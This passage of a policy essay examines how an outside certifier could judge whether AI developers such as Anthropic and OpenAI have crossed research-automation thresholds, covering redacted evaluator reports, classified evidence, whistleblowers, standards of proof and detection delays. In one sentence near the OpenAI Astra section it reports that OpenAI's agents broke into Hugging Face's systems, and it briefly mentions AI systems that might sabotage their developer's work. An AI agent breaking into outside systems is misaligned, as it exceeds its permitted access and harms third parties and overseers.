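But Anthropic alone decided what counted as sensitive. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. Some secrets don't stay sensitive for long. Anthropic published its pretraining loss curve on 4 December, a month after METR's report, once OpenAI had released its own. A fixed date for reviewing each redaction would let a company protect its current research without hiding the evidence forever.

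*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) argues for publishing much more. Outsiders will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, Cotra writes, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Evaluators who explain their evidence and methods are easier to judge, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Scientists outside the industry could also join the debate. They stand to lose from a catastrophe and would gain much less than company staff from faster AI development.

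Cotra also points out that competitors mostly learn about each other's work from what they publish, because sharing it privately is difficult socially and legally. She wants them to learn safety methods this way. Anthropic redacted METR's text because competitors would learn from it how to go faster. For many risks, a company could publish what it knows about safeguards and keep the rest private. This is harder for research automation, because evidence that a company has sped up often also shows how it did so.

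### What a reader can still conclude

METR saw the full evidence before reaching its conclusions, so the redactions did not distort its judgement, but they removed most of the ways readers could check it. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers have to take some conclusions on trust more than others. METR published its main estimate that progress sped up by a factor of 1.9, along with a range from other methods. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of those methods fitted the data about equally well. So the published evidence supports a speedup, but it doesn't show whether the factor is nearer 1.3 or 2.

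Readers have almost no evidence about what caused the speed-up. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is mostly responsible for the current pace, so METR's figure of about 80 per cent has no published argument behind it. A reader who trusts METR can still accept that automation accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, which is what Anthropic's policy requires, even if the true share is well below 80 per cent.

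Readers know that some members of the METR team did not share the main conclusion, but can't weigh the disagreement without the evidence behind it. A certifier that has to withhold evidence could at least publish the number of dissenters and say whether they thought the estimate was too high or too low.

### Evidence that a government has classified

Governments can have evidence that no company or evaluator holds. Intelligence agencies may learn about foreign laboratories from informants, intercepted messages or satellite images of data centres. This may be the only evidence about a foreign developer that says little about its research. Governments also produce secret evidence when they test models on national security work. One example would be the National Security Agency's data on how much AI helps with code-breaking, which the Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have.

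A company can disclose its own secrets at little risk to anyone else, but a government that publishes intelligence may expose the person or method that supplied it. For example, if American officials revealed the scores of an unreleased Chinese model, its developer would start looking for whoever had leaked them.

Intelligence is also poorly suited to measuring an acceleration factor, which requires a series of comparable scores over several model generations. A satellite image shows the size of a data centre, but not whether AI is choosing the experiments that run there. The certifier can't interview the foreign staff or repeat their tests. Secret evidence could give good grounds for suspecting that a foreign developer has automated much of its research, but it would rarely show that the pace of progress had doubled.

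An official who controls secret evidence can choose which parts to release. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrote a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and a shorter version for the public. The public version left out many of the caveats and did not name the agencies that disagreed. A Senate committee later criticised it for making the conclusions look more certain than they were. A government that wanted to justify its own AI programme could overstate a rival's progress in the same way.

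### Making a secret finding credible

Outside reviewers with security clearance can check classified evidence without publishing it. Britain tried this in 2016, when Parliament was debating the intelligence agencies' powers to collect data in bulk. David Anderson, the country's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined about 60 secret case studies with a small cleared team. They reported publicly that the agencies had proved their need for three of the four powers but not yet for the fourth. Readers still had to trust the team, but its members did not work for the agencies that wanted the powers.

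The same method would be slower for research automation, because few people have both the necessary skills and a security clearance. The United States generally grants clearances only to citizens, and many AI researchers there are foreign nationals. A confidentiality agreement is enough for a company's secrets, so METR's staff needed no clearance at Anthropic.

A certifier could also publish its finding and put the full reasons in a secret annex. Later investigators could check the annex, and a certifier that knows they will read it has more reason to be careful. The Iraq estimate shows the danger of a public version that leaves out doubts recorded in the secret one. The public finding should include every doubt and dissent that appears in the annex, even where it must omit the evidence behind them.

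The easiest remedy is for the certifier to state how far its conclusion depends on withheld material. METR (2026) did something close to this when it judged the February risk report both with and without later evidence. A certifier could likewise give one estimate from the published evidence and another from all the evidence. But a large gap between the two would reveal something about the secret evidence to rivals. If the published data implied a factor of 1.4 and the full data implied 2, they would know that the hidden measures were much stronger.

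Legislators, who answer to voters, could see the evidence in private, but they may not be able to judge it if they can't discuss it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, received a secret briefing on a surveillance programme. He wrote to the vice president that he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A briefing on acceleration factors would be just as hard to evaluate without staff, so any private disclosure to Congress should include technical staff whom the members choose.

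### Protected whistleblowers

Reviewers and annexes help only if the certifier has seen the evidence. If a developer withholds it, whistleblowers can help. The 200 or more Anthropic employees who receive the unredacted risk report could notice if the public version is misleading. METR has called for much stronger whistleblower protections to assure the public that developers follow their own policies.

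Existing American whistleblower protections fit research automation badly. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. A wrong finding about the pace of research may not count as either. SB 53 is also unlikely to protect an outside evaluator's staff. Federal law lets people give trade secrets to officials or a lawyer in confidence to report a suspected violation, but a company that misjudges its own voluntary threshold has not necessarily broken any law.

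Anthropic's use of a prospectus gives its employees a better way to raise concerns. An employee who believed that the November determination was false or misleading could report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports. Government staff who handle classified evidence can take urgent concerns to an inspector general, who can pass them to the intelligence committees in Congress. The law does not protect staff who give classified material to a newspaper.

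Informal pressure can matter as much as the law. In 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports.

A whistleblower is most useful for exposing a hidden record, such as a benchmark that a company left out. But two honest researchers could estimate factors of 1.8 and 2.1 from the same data, and neither would have misconduct to report.

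### METR's proposal for telling the public more

On 27 June 2025, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, a preliminary paper that it described as below its usual publication standard. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR thought developers disclosed too little for others to identify risks. It suggested they share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, including models they never release.

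METR warned that developers might avoid looking for risks they would then have to disclose, and that disclosure could leak competitive information. It therefore proposed several levels of disclosure, in which a developer could give some information to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of the public.

The severity of the first drawback depends on what developers must disclose. A company can avoid learning that a model is dangerous by not running the test, but it can't easily avoid knowing how many researchers it employs, how much computing power it used for training, or when it gave staff a new model. A duty to disclose these basic facts would give it little reason to stay ignorant. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would be more exposed to this problem because it lets NIST ask for figures on AI use that a company already keeps, and a company could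 respond by keeping fewer.

Disclosing less to the public than to an evaluator also reduces the competitive harm. A developer could publish the growth rate of its capability index, as Anthropic let METR do, and show an evaluator the scores and methods behind it. The public would learn about changes in pace without learning how the company achieved them. METR has compared this to how security researchers handle software flaws, where responsible disclosure isn't always immediate. It also concedes that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft.

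## How strong must the evidence be, and who bears the burden of proof?

A certifier that sees all the evidence may still be left with a range of estimates. METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic's data, estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes Anthropic's threshold of 2. To decide, a certifier needs a standard of proof, which sets how probable a crossing must be before it counts, and a burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence falls short.

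### Four standards of proof

Under the loosest standard, a threshold counts as crossed when nobody can rule it out. A chance of a few per cent is enough, and the certifier needs no positive evidence. A "plausible" standard requires some evidence that the threshold has been crossed, though the crossing may still be unlikely.

"More likely than not" means a chance above 50 per cent, and American courts use it in most civil lawsuits. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a stricter standard, which courts don't quantify but lawyers often put at about 75 per cent. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979) the Supreme Court required it before a state could commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely, because a mistake would hurt that person much more than it would hurt the state.

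"Plausible" is the hardest of these terms to define. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. METR's usage is a little clearer, because it called a July crossing plausible even though most of the researchers involved leaned against it.

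### Which standard each company uses

None of the three developers attaches a probability to its research threshold. Anthropic's policy does contain wording that implies a standard of evidence, and that wording differs between conditions.

| What Anthropic must judge | Wording | Standard it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether progress has doubled or will double | "observe or expect" | More likely than not |
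| Whether automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling | "plausible" | Plausible |
| Whether progress will accelerate further if the trend continues | "seems likely" | More likely than not |
| Whether it is far enough ahead of competitors that it must delay development until it can contain the risk | "clear evidence" | Clear and convincing |

The last row concerns what Anthropic does after a crossing. Fairly weak evidence about causes can be enough to meet its threshold, but the company promises to delay development only on stronger evidence about its competitors. It needs either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. In the second case, Anthropic would delay as needed until its own precautions matched theirs.

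From October 2024, Anthropic required "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far" from its thresholds. It could then release a model if the model was far enough below the thresholds or if stricter safeguards were in place. The company therefore bore the burden of proof, and failing to rule out a crossing had much the same effect as finding one. The current policy, which grew out of the February 2026 rewrite, has no such requirement for the research threshold. That threshold counts as crossed only if Anthropic determines that it has been.

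A developer can also protect itself against weak evidence by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's testing rules included a sixfold buffer until October 2024, when the company dropped the figure because the science of evaluation was not mature enough for it to determine how large the margin should be. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose, but its definitions of the research levels make no allowance for doubt.

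OpenAI has applied two standards of evidence to the same threshold. In August 2026 it tightened its safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had reached Critical for cyberattack, but it gave the model that rating only after finding positive evidence. For AI self-improvement, it set an indicative test score in advance and reported that GPT-6 Astra fell short of it.

### Weighing the two mistakes

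Economists and statisticians have a simple way to choose between these standards. Let *p* be the probability that a company has crossed its threshold, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a missed crossing.

If the certifier declares a crossing, it makes a mistake only when there was none, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *pM*. Declaring is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*. Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), and so:

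*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed crossing does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the probability needed to certify a crossing is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

| Cost of a missed crossing, compared with a false alarm | Chance of a crossing needed to declare one |
|---|---|
| One third as much | 75% |
| The same | 50% |
| 3 times as much | 25% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |

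Every standard of proof therefore implies a view about which mistake is worse. An official who requires clear and convincing evidence, taken as a 75 per cent probability, treats a false alarm as three times as bad as a missed crossing. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. By the same formula, a court that shared his view would convict only if the probability of guilt were above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

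*M* should include only the harm that a declaration would prevent. Suppose an unprepared crossing would do 100 units of harm. If better logs and monitoring cost 1 unit and would prevent 9, the bar for requiring them is 10 per cent. If a halt to development costs 50 units and would prevent 50, the bar for a halt is 50 per cent. The same evidence could then justify a determination at Anthropic, which plans better logs and monitoring, but not at OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a halt.

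The formula requires estimates of the harm from each kind of error, but nobody knows how much harm a missed crossing would do, and people who agree on the evidence can disagree about it. The formula still makes such disagreements easier to see, because anyone who proposes a standard of evidence can state the ratio of harms they assume.

### METR's estimate against each bar

METR's published figures allow a rough estimate of the chance that Anthropic's factor exceeded 2. Because the factor is a ratio, it is natural to assume that its logarithm follows a bell curve.

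1. The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 2.8, the ends of the interval, are 0.41 and 1.03, which are 0.62 apart.
2. A 95 per cent interval on a bell curve spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.62 / 3.92, or about 0.16.
3. The logarithm of 1.9 is 0.64 and that of 2 is 0.69. The gap of 0.05 is about a third of a standard deviation.
4. About 37 per cent of a bell curve lies more than a third of a standard deviation above its centre.

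A chance of roughly 40 per cent is too high to rule out, and most people would call it plausible. It is well above the 10 per cent bar, but it falls short of "more likely than not" and well short of "clear and convincing". On this estimate, a certifier should declare a crossing if it thinks a missed crossing is at least 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

The result depends heavily on where the curve is centred. METR's interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, where its midpoint is 2.05, not 1.9. Centring the curve on 2.05 raises the chance of exceeding 2 to 56 per cent, which passes the "more likely than not" test.

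| Chance that the factor exceeds | Curve centred on 1.9 | Curve centred on 2.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 98% |
| 1.7 | 76% | 88% |
| 2 | 37% | 56% |
| 2.5 | 4% | 11% |

Both curves give a more than 90 per cent chance that progress had sped up by a factor of more than 1.5. If Anthropic had set its threshold there, the choice of standard of proof would hardly have mattered. The harm also doesn't jump when the factor reaches 2. If the true factor is 1.95, a declaration is technically a false alarm, but the resulting precautions are almost as useful as they would be at 2.

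The calculation also assumes that METR's main method is the right one. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Estimates also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. METR's estimate using all developers' models was 1.4. If that is the right centre and the spread is the same, the chance of exceeding 2 is only about 1 per cent. A certifier who thought 1.4 had a one-in-three chance of being right, and 1.9 a two-in-three chance, would put the chance of exceeding 2 at about 25 per cent. For that chance to fall below the 10 per cent bar, the certifier would have to be about 75 per cent sure of 1.4.

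Reading a confidence interval as a set of probabilities is also a shortcut, because it ignores what the certifier had good reason to believe beforehand. Someone who had expected a factor of 1.2, as some well-informed researchers did, would reasonably end up below 37 per cent. METR's own conclusion that progress was likely "around" twice as fast doesn't settle the matter either, because "around" covers figures on both sides of 2.

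Doubt about causes would lower the figure further. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence. Suppose a certifier thought that, if progress had doubled, there was a 75 per cent chance AI had caused enough of the doubling. The chance of a crossing would then fall from 37 to 28 per cent. Anthropic's policy avoids this discount because automation only has to be a plausible cause. The policy's use of "expect" also makes a crossing easier to establish, since a company whose pace is rising is more likely to reach a factor of 2 within a year than to have reached it already.

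### When the tests run out

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence stops being informative. If one model solves 95 of 100 test tasks and its successor solves 98, the test can't show whether the successor is slightly better or far better. Anthropic was in roughly this position in August.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the default presumption determines the finding. Anthropic's default has been "not crossed", so it could report in August that it had become less confident without changing its finding. Under its 2024 rule, tests that no longer worked would have made it harder for the company to show that its models were far from the threshold.

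Chemical regulation shows how much it can matter who bears the burden of proof. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let tens of thousands of chemicals stay on sale. The Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, or that people were widely exposed to it, before it could order the manufacturer to run tests. It ordered tests on only about 200 of them in four decades. The European Union reversed the burden in 2007 with its "no data, no market" rule, which requires manufacturers to register safety data before selling a chemical in quantity.

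A presumption that the threshold has been crossed would give AI developers a similar reason to produce evidence. Suppose a certifier assumes every large developer has reached a factor of 2 until it shows otherwise. A company whose records point to 1.2 will hand them over at once. The certifier can then reasonably assume that the companies still silent have higher figures, which gives a company at 1.5 a reason to disclose its records too. In the end, only companies with something to hide stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. Under a presumption of no crossing, a company gains nothing by replacing a test that is no longer useful, and it may lose.

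This argument assumes that a company wants to avoid the finding. A company that expected the finding to impress investors could stay silent and be presumed to have crossed the threshold. Developers could also hand over only the records that help them, so the certifier would have to specify in advance which records it wanted.

A strict burden of proof can also lead a certifier to the wrong answer. METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report only because of evidence from outside the report. A certifier applying a strict burden of proof would have ruled against Anthropic, even though METR believed the company was right about the risk.

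The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model above a computing limit belongs in the systemic-risk category, but it lets the developer argue otherwise. The limit works as a trigger because computing operations are fairly easy to count.

A rule for research automation could use test scores instead. Once a developer's best model scored near the maximum on the agreed tests, the certifier would switch to presuming that the threshold had been crossed, until the developer produced a harder test or opened its records. The certifier would have to choose the tests, because a developer could pick ones that are hard for reasons unrelated to research and never score near the maximum.

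Anthropic's policy recommends that, after a crossing, developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that nobody will use their models to cause a catastrophe and that the models won't cause one themselves. It also recommends that the analysis meet "very high evidentiary standards". This is a heavy burden of proof, but the policy only recommends it, and it doesn't help a certifier decide whether the crossing has happened.

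### Anthropic's precaution in 2025

A finding about another risk shows how a low standard of evidence works in practice. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards it called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which included filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

Anthropic applied these safeguards to Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it described the move as precautionary and provisional. It could still rule out a need for the next level of safeguards, so the low standard of evidence did not lead it to adopt those too.

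The policy then in force made this fairly easy. Anthropic could release a model near the threshold as long as the ASL-3 safeguards were in place, and it had already built them, so a false alarm would use some computing power and cause some questions to be wrongly blocked. In the cost rule, *F* was small, so a low bar for evidence made sense.

Anthropic never had to settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It has kept the safeguards since, and its current policy promises to maintain or improve them. But it had also made them easier to meet eight days before the release, when, according to the policy's change log, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders and insiders under a state's control. It argued that the threats in question did not depend on such insiders. That may be right, but a developer that sets a low bar for a finding can also weaken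 the safeguards that the finding requires.

### OpenAI's finding on Astra in 2026

OpenAI began in the same way but later settled the question. Its framework rates a model Critical for cyberattack if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

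On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for Astra, its then-unreleased model. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet tighter security rules and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

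On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and used far less text. It also discovered two unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

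The most persuasive evidence came from expert-led tests against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that started when the browser opened a web page, escaped the isolation that normally confines a page, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

A working attack is strong evidence because it either runs or it doesn't. OpenAI still had to use judgement, since its definition refers to "many" systems and the expert tests it described covered one browser and one operating system. But the case for a crossing was far stronger in September than in August. OpenAI first acted because it couldn't rule out a crossing, and later gave the formal rating on evidence that was at least close to clear and convincing.

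Because of the precaution, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It warned customers that safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so that pause shouldn't count as an effect of the August finding.

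Research automation has no equivalent of a working attack, because no single demonstration can show that the pace of a company's progress has doubled. The evidence arrives gradually and can be interpreted in several ways, so a developer that declares it "cannot rule out" a doubling may still be unable to do so months later.

### The case against a low bar

If a certifier declares a crossing whenever the chance reaches 10 per cent, most of its declarations may be false alarms. If it reviewed five developers that each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of having crossed, it would declare five crossings, and on average 4.5 would be wrong. Under the cost rule this is acceptable, because catching one real crossing is worth nine false alarms, but governments and the public may disagree.

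People who have heard several false alarms may ignore the next warning. If they act on only a fraction *h* of declarations, a declaration prevents only that fraction of the harm, and the bar for declaring a crossing becomes *F* / (*F* + *hM*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a missed crossing. If a missed crossing is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the bar rises from 10 to 18 per cent when people act on half of the declarations, and to 50 per cent when they act on one in nine. A certifier that starts with a low bar can therefore lose so much credibility through false alarms that it needs a higher one.

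A finding of "cannot rule out" may soon apply to every leading AI developer, which could make it as uninformative as the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States introduced in 2002. The national alert level never dropped below yellow, for "elevated", and the government scrapped the scheme in 2011 because it gave people little information they could use.

A low bar also becomes hard to sustain when crossing it has serious consequences. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under its earlier policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. The policy set a fairly low bar for finding that a threshold had been crossed and a very high one for continuing to train. Anthropic gave up that pledge in February 2026, partly because it didn't want to bind itself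 while competitors "are blazing ahead".

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, argues that people had misread the earlier policy as binding, because Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. If so, the strict rule offered less protection than it seemed to. Either way, a certifier should expect a developer to fight or rewrite a rule that lets weak evidence stop its work, especially if its rivals face no such rule.

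The cost formula also stops distinguishing between companies if a missed crossing could lead to human extinction. *M* is then so large that the standard of proof falls close to zero, and every company counts as having already crossed its threshold. People who believe the stakes are that high have a good argument for strong precautions at all times, but that argument doesn't depend on a threshold.

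These objections are strongest against a single declaration that triggers every consequence at once. OpenAI partly avoided them by attaching reversible measures to its weak finding in August and keeping the formal rating for stronger evidence. Anthropic's policy takes a similar approach to AI systems that might sabotage their developer's work. The safety case can be simple while the risk is merely plausible but must become more thorough as the risk gets harder to rule out. For research automation, a developer could be required to keep full logs and open its records to evaluators once the chance of a crossing reached 10 per cent, and to limit training only once a crossing was more likely than not. At METR's central estimate, Anthropic would have had to keep the logs and open its records but not limit training.

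## Can a crossing be declared as it happens, or only afterwards?

A rule that tightens as a crossing becomes more probable works only if the certifier learns of the change in time, and evidence about the pace of research arrives late. Benchmark scores published for a model in October reflect experiments that its developers ran months earlier, and a certifier needs scores from several successive models to see a change of pace.

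### How long a doubling stays hidden

Suppose a company's capability index normally rises 1 point a month. The company finishes one model a month, and the scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. Then the pace doubles to 2 points a month, and an analyst fits a straight line through the scores of the new models. The standard error of that line's slope shows how far chance alone tends to move it. For *n* monthly models with scatter *σ*, it is:

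*σ* / √(*n*(*n*² − 1) / 12)

The analyst wants the new slope to be at least two standard errors above the old one, a common bar for ruling out chance. The slopes differ by 1 point, so the standard error must be 0.5 or less. The standard error is 3/√28, or 0.57, with seven models and 3/√42, or 0.46, with eight. The doubling therefore takes about eight months to detect, during which the company makes sixteen months of progress at the old rate.

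Even then the analyst has only slightly better than even odds of detecting it, because chance lowers the measured slope as often as it raises it. A 90 per cent chance of detection takes eleven models. If the analyst estimates the old slope from just twelve earlier models, nine models are needed instead of eight. A company that finishes a model every two months needs five, which takes ten months.

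| New pace, compared with the old | Monthly models needed | Normal progress made by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13 | 19.5 months |
| 2 times | 8 | 16 months |
| 3 times | 5 | 15 months |
| 4 times | 4 | 16 months |

A bigger speed-up is detected in less calendar time, but in every case the company makes more than a year of normal progress first. Saturated tests make the wait longer. If they registered only half of the extra progress, a doubling would look like a 1.5-fold speed-up. Detecting it would take thirteen models, and by then the company would have made 26 months of normal progress.

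### Two speed-ups that took time to see

The example's figures are close to real ones. Anthropic's index had been rising 13.6 points a year when Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026 and scored 5.8 points above the trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd considered several explanations. The score might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up with its rivals. Anthropic might have used an unusual amount of computing power on one model, which cost customers about five times as much. AI might have learned general skills that make further gains on such tests easier, or it might already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Todd thought a fluke or a one-off increase in computing power most plausible.

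Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1 point above the old line, within the normal scatter. Someone who certified a doubling based on Mythos Preview would have looked wrong within weeks. By November METR had scores for more models, including unreleased ones, and estimated a factor of 1.9.

An earlier acceleration took longer to establish. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent increase in the rate at which the best models were improving to April 2024, using models released up to 17 December 2025, twenty months later. Todd points out that in early 2024 people were saying that progress from larger training runs was hitting a wall. Epoch AI also found a 40 per cent speed-up on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, but dated it to October 2024. A certifier would therefore have had two possible dates for the crossing, six months apart.

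More data doesn't always give a precise answer. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve against its data but couldn't determine a growth rate, because several accelerating curves predicted later scores about equally well. It also had to correct for release timing, because a company that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster.

### Leading and lagging signals

A speed-up passes through several stages before it shows up in an index. Models become able to do a research task, staff start to rely on them for it, research goes faster, and that research produces better models. A signal from an early stage gives more warning but less certainty that the later stages will follow.

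In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed fourteen measures and warned that many of them record automation that has already happened. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported in *When AI Builds AI* on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They expect benchmarks to give early signals, because models acquire abilities before people use them, while signs from inside companies lag.

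| Signal | Leading or lagging | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skill | Leading | Test tasks are tidier than real research, and models may have seen the answers in training |
| Time saved, by staff's own estimate | Lags adoption, leads the benchmark slope | New tools impress people, who later take them for granted. Staff stop counting tasks that are no longer part of their job |
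| Share of major research decisions that AI makes or shapes | Lagging | Researchers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations, and the share says nothing about the quality of the decisions |
| Share of computing power that a company spends running its own AI | Lagging | It falls when models become cheaper to run, and it shifts with customer demand |
| Slope of benchmark scores | Lags the most | One unusually large model, or a company catching up with rivals, can steepen it |

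Time saved is in the middle because it can be an early or a late sign, depending on the question. Toner and colleagues list researchers' impressions among the trailing signs, which is right for someone asking whether AI has begun to do research. But those impressions are an early sign for Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, which concerns the pace of capabilities, because researchers notice their work going faster before the resulting models exist.

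This signal had a rough test in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview, about double what they had reported with Opus 4.6 in February. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calculates that a true fourfold gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, but calls a gain of that size very unlikely. By Todd's account, Ryan Greenblatt put the real gain at about 1.6 times, which implies progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR's estimate in the autumn was much nearer to the speedup that the staff figure implied. The staff may still have been exaggerating in the spring, but a certifier who had taken the poll seriously would have had about half a year's warning.

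Another weakness of measuring how much work AI does is that the last tasks to be automated affect the pace of research most. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of research work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If we ignore limits on chips, research then goes ten times as fast. Raising AI's share by only five points, to 95 per cent, brings research to twenty times its original speed. Chan and colleagues warn of this case, in which AI takes over the one activity that had been holding up the rest.

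The benchmarks have a similar gap. Toner and colleagues rank research skills from engineering, through conducting experiments and generating ideas, to setting a research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels and expect little data on them until shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they suggest tracking how quickly models move from one level to the next.

### Declaring on a forecast

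A certifier could avoid the delay by declaring a crossing when it expects one, as Anthropic did in November. The company told investors that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. Zinner argues that waiting for a faster benchmark trend can cause a safety decision to lag behind the work it is supposed to govern.

How much a delay in detection matters depends on what follows a doubling. Cotra calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. If that is even roughly right, a rule that takes eight months to detect a doubling would use up most of the time left to respond. The delay would matter little if progress hit a bottleneck instead.

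Experts disagree about which of these will happen, and new data may not persuade them. At the workshop, Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress and people who expected a plateau could both explain away evidence against their view. For example, models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, and optimists could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. A certifier who declares a crossing based on forecasts may therefore be choosing which group of experts to believe.

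A forecast becomes much more useful if someone can check it later. A company could state that its index will rise at least twice as fast as the baseline over the next twelve months, and name the models and tests that count. If the figures are commercially sensitive, it could give them to an evaluator, who would publish only whether the forecast came true. Anthropic's November filing gave no figure or date of this kind.

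### Declaring on observation

American recessions are certified months after they begin. A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit, sets their start and end dates. It looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, and it waits for enough data to avoid major revisions. On 1 December 2008 it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. By then the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed and Congress had passed both a stimulus and a bank rescue.

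The committee can announce a recession after it has ended. In April 1991 it announced that a recession had begun the previous July, and it later determined that this recession had ended in March. In 2020 it announced a recession only four months after the start, because the pandemic shrank the economy so suddenly that there was little to argue about, but that recession had also already ended.

These delays did little harm because the authorities didn't need the committee's finding to act. The Federal Reserve started cutting interest rates in September 2007, before the recession began. The committee can therefore be slow and careful, and its dates have lasted. But if a law made safeguards depend on a certifier's finding about research automation, they would be delayed while the certifier deliberated. The certifier would also have worse data, since government agencies publish employment figures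 every month and no one publishes monthly figures on the pace of AI research.

### Declaring provisionally

A third policy is to declare early on weak evidence and confirm or withdraw the finding later. In the worked example, a certifier could declare provisionally when the new slope was one standard error above the old one. That takes about five models instead of eight, so the finding comes after ten months of normal progress instead of sixteen. If nothing had changed, a single check at that level would raise a false alarm about one time in six, compared with one in forty-four at two standard errors. Repeating the check every month would make a false alarm more likely.

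Economists have a rule that works this way. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then at the Federal Reserve, proposed sending money to households automatically whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The rule would have given a signal months before the committee's 2008 announcement. It also gave a signal in July 2024, but no recession followed. A false alarm matters little if the measures it triggers are cheap.

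Withdrawing a provisional finding can be harder than making it. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug on early evidence if the manufacturer then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on these terms. Results from that trial, reported in 2019, showed no benefit. The company, which had a financial interest in keeping the drug on the market, contested the withdrawal, and the agency did not remove the drug until 2023.

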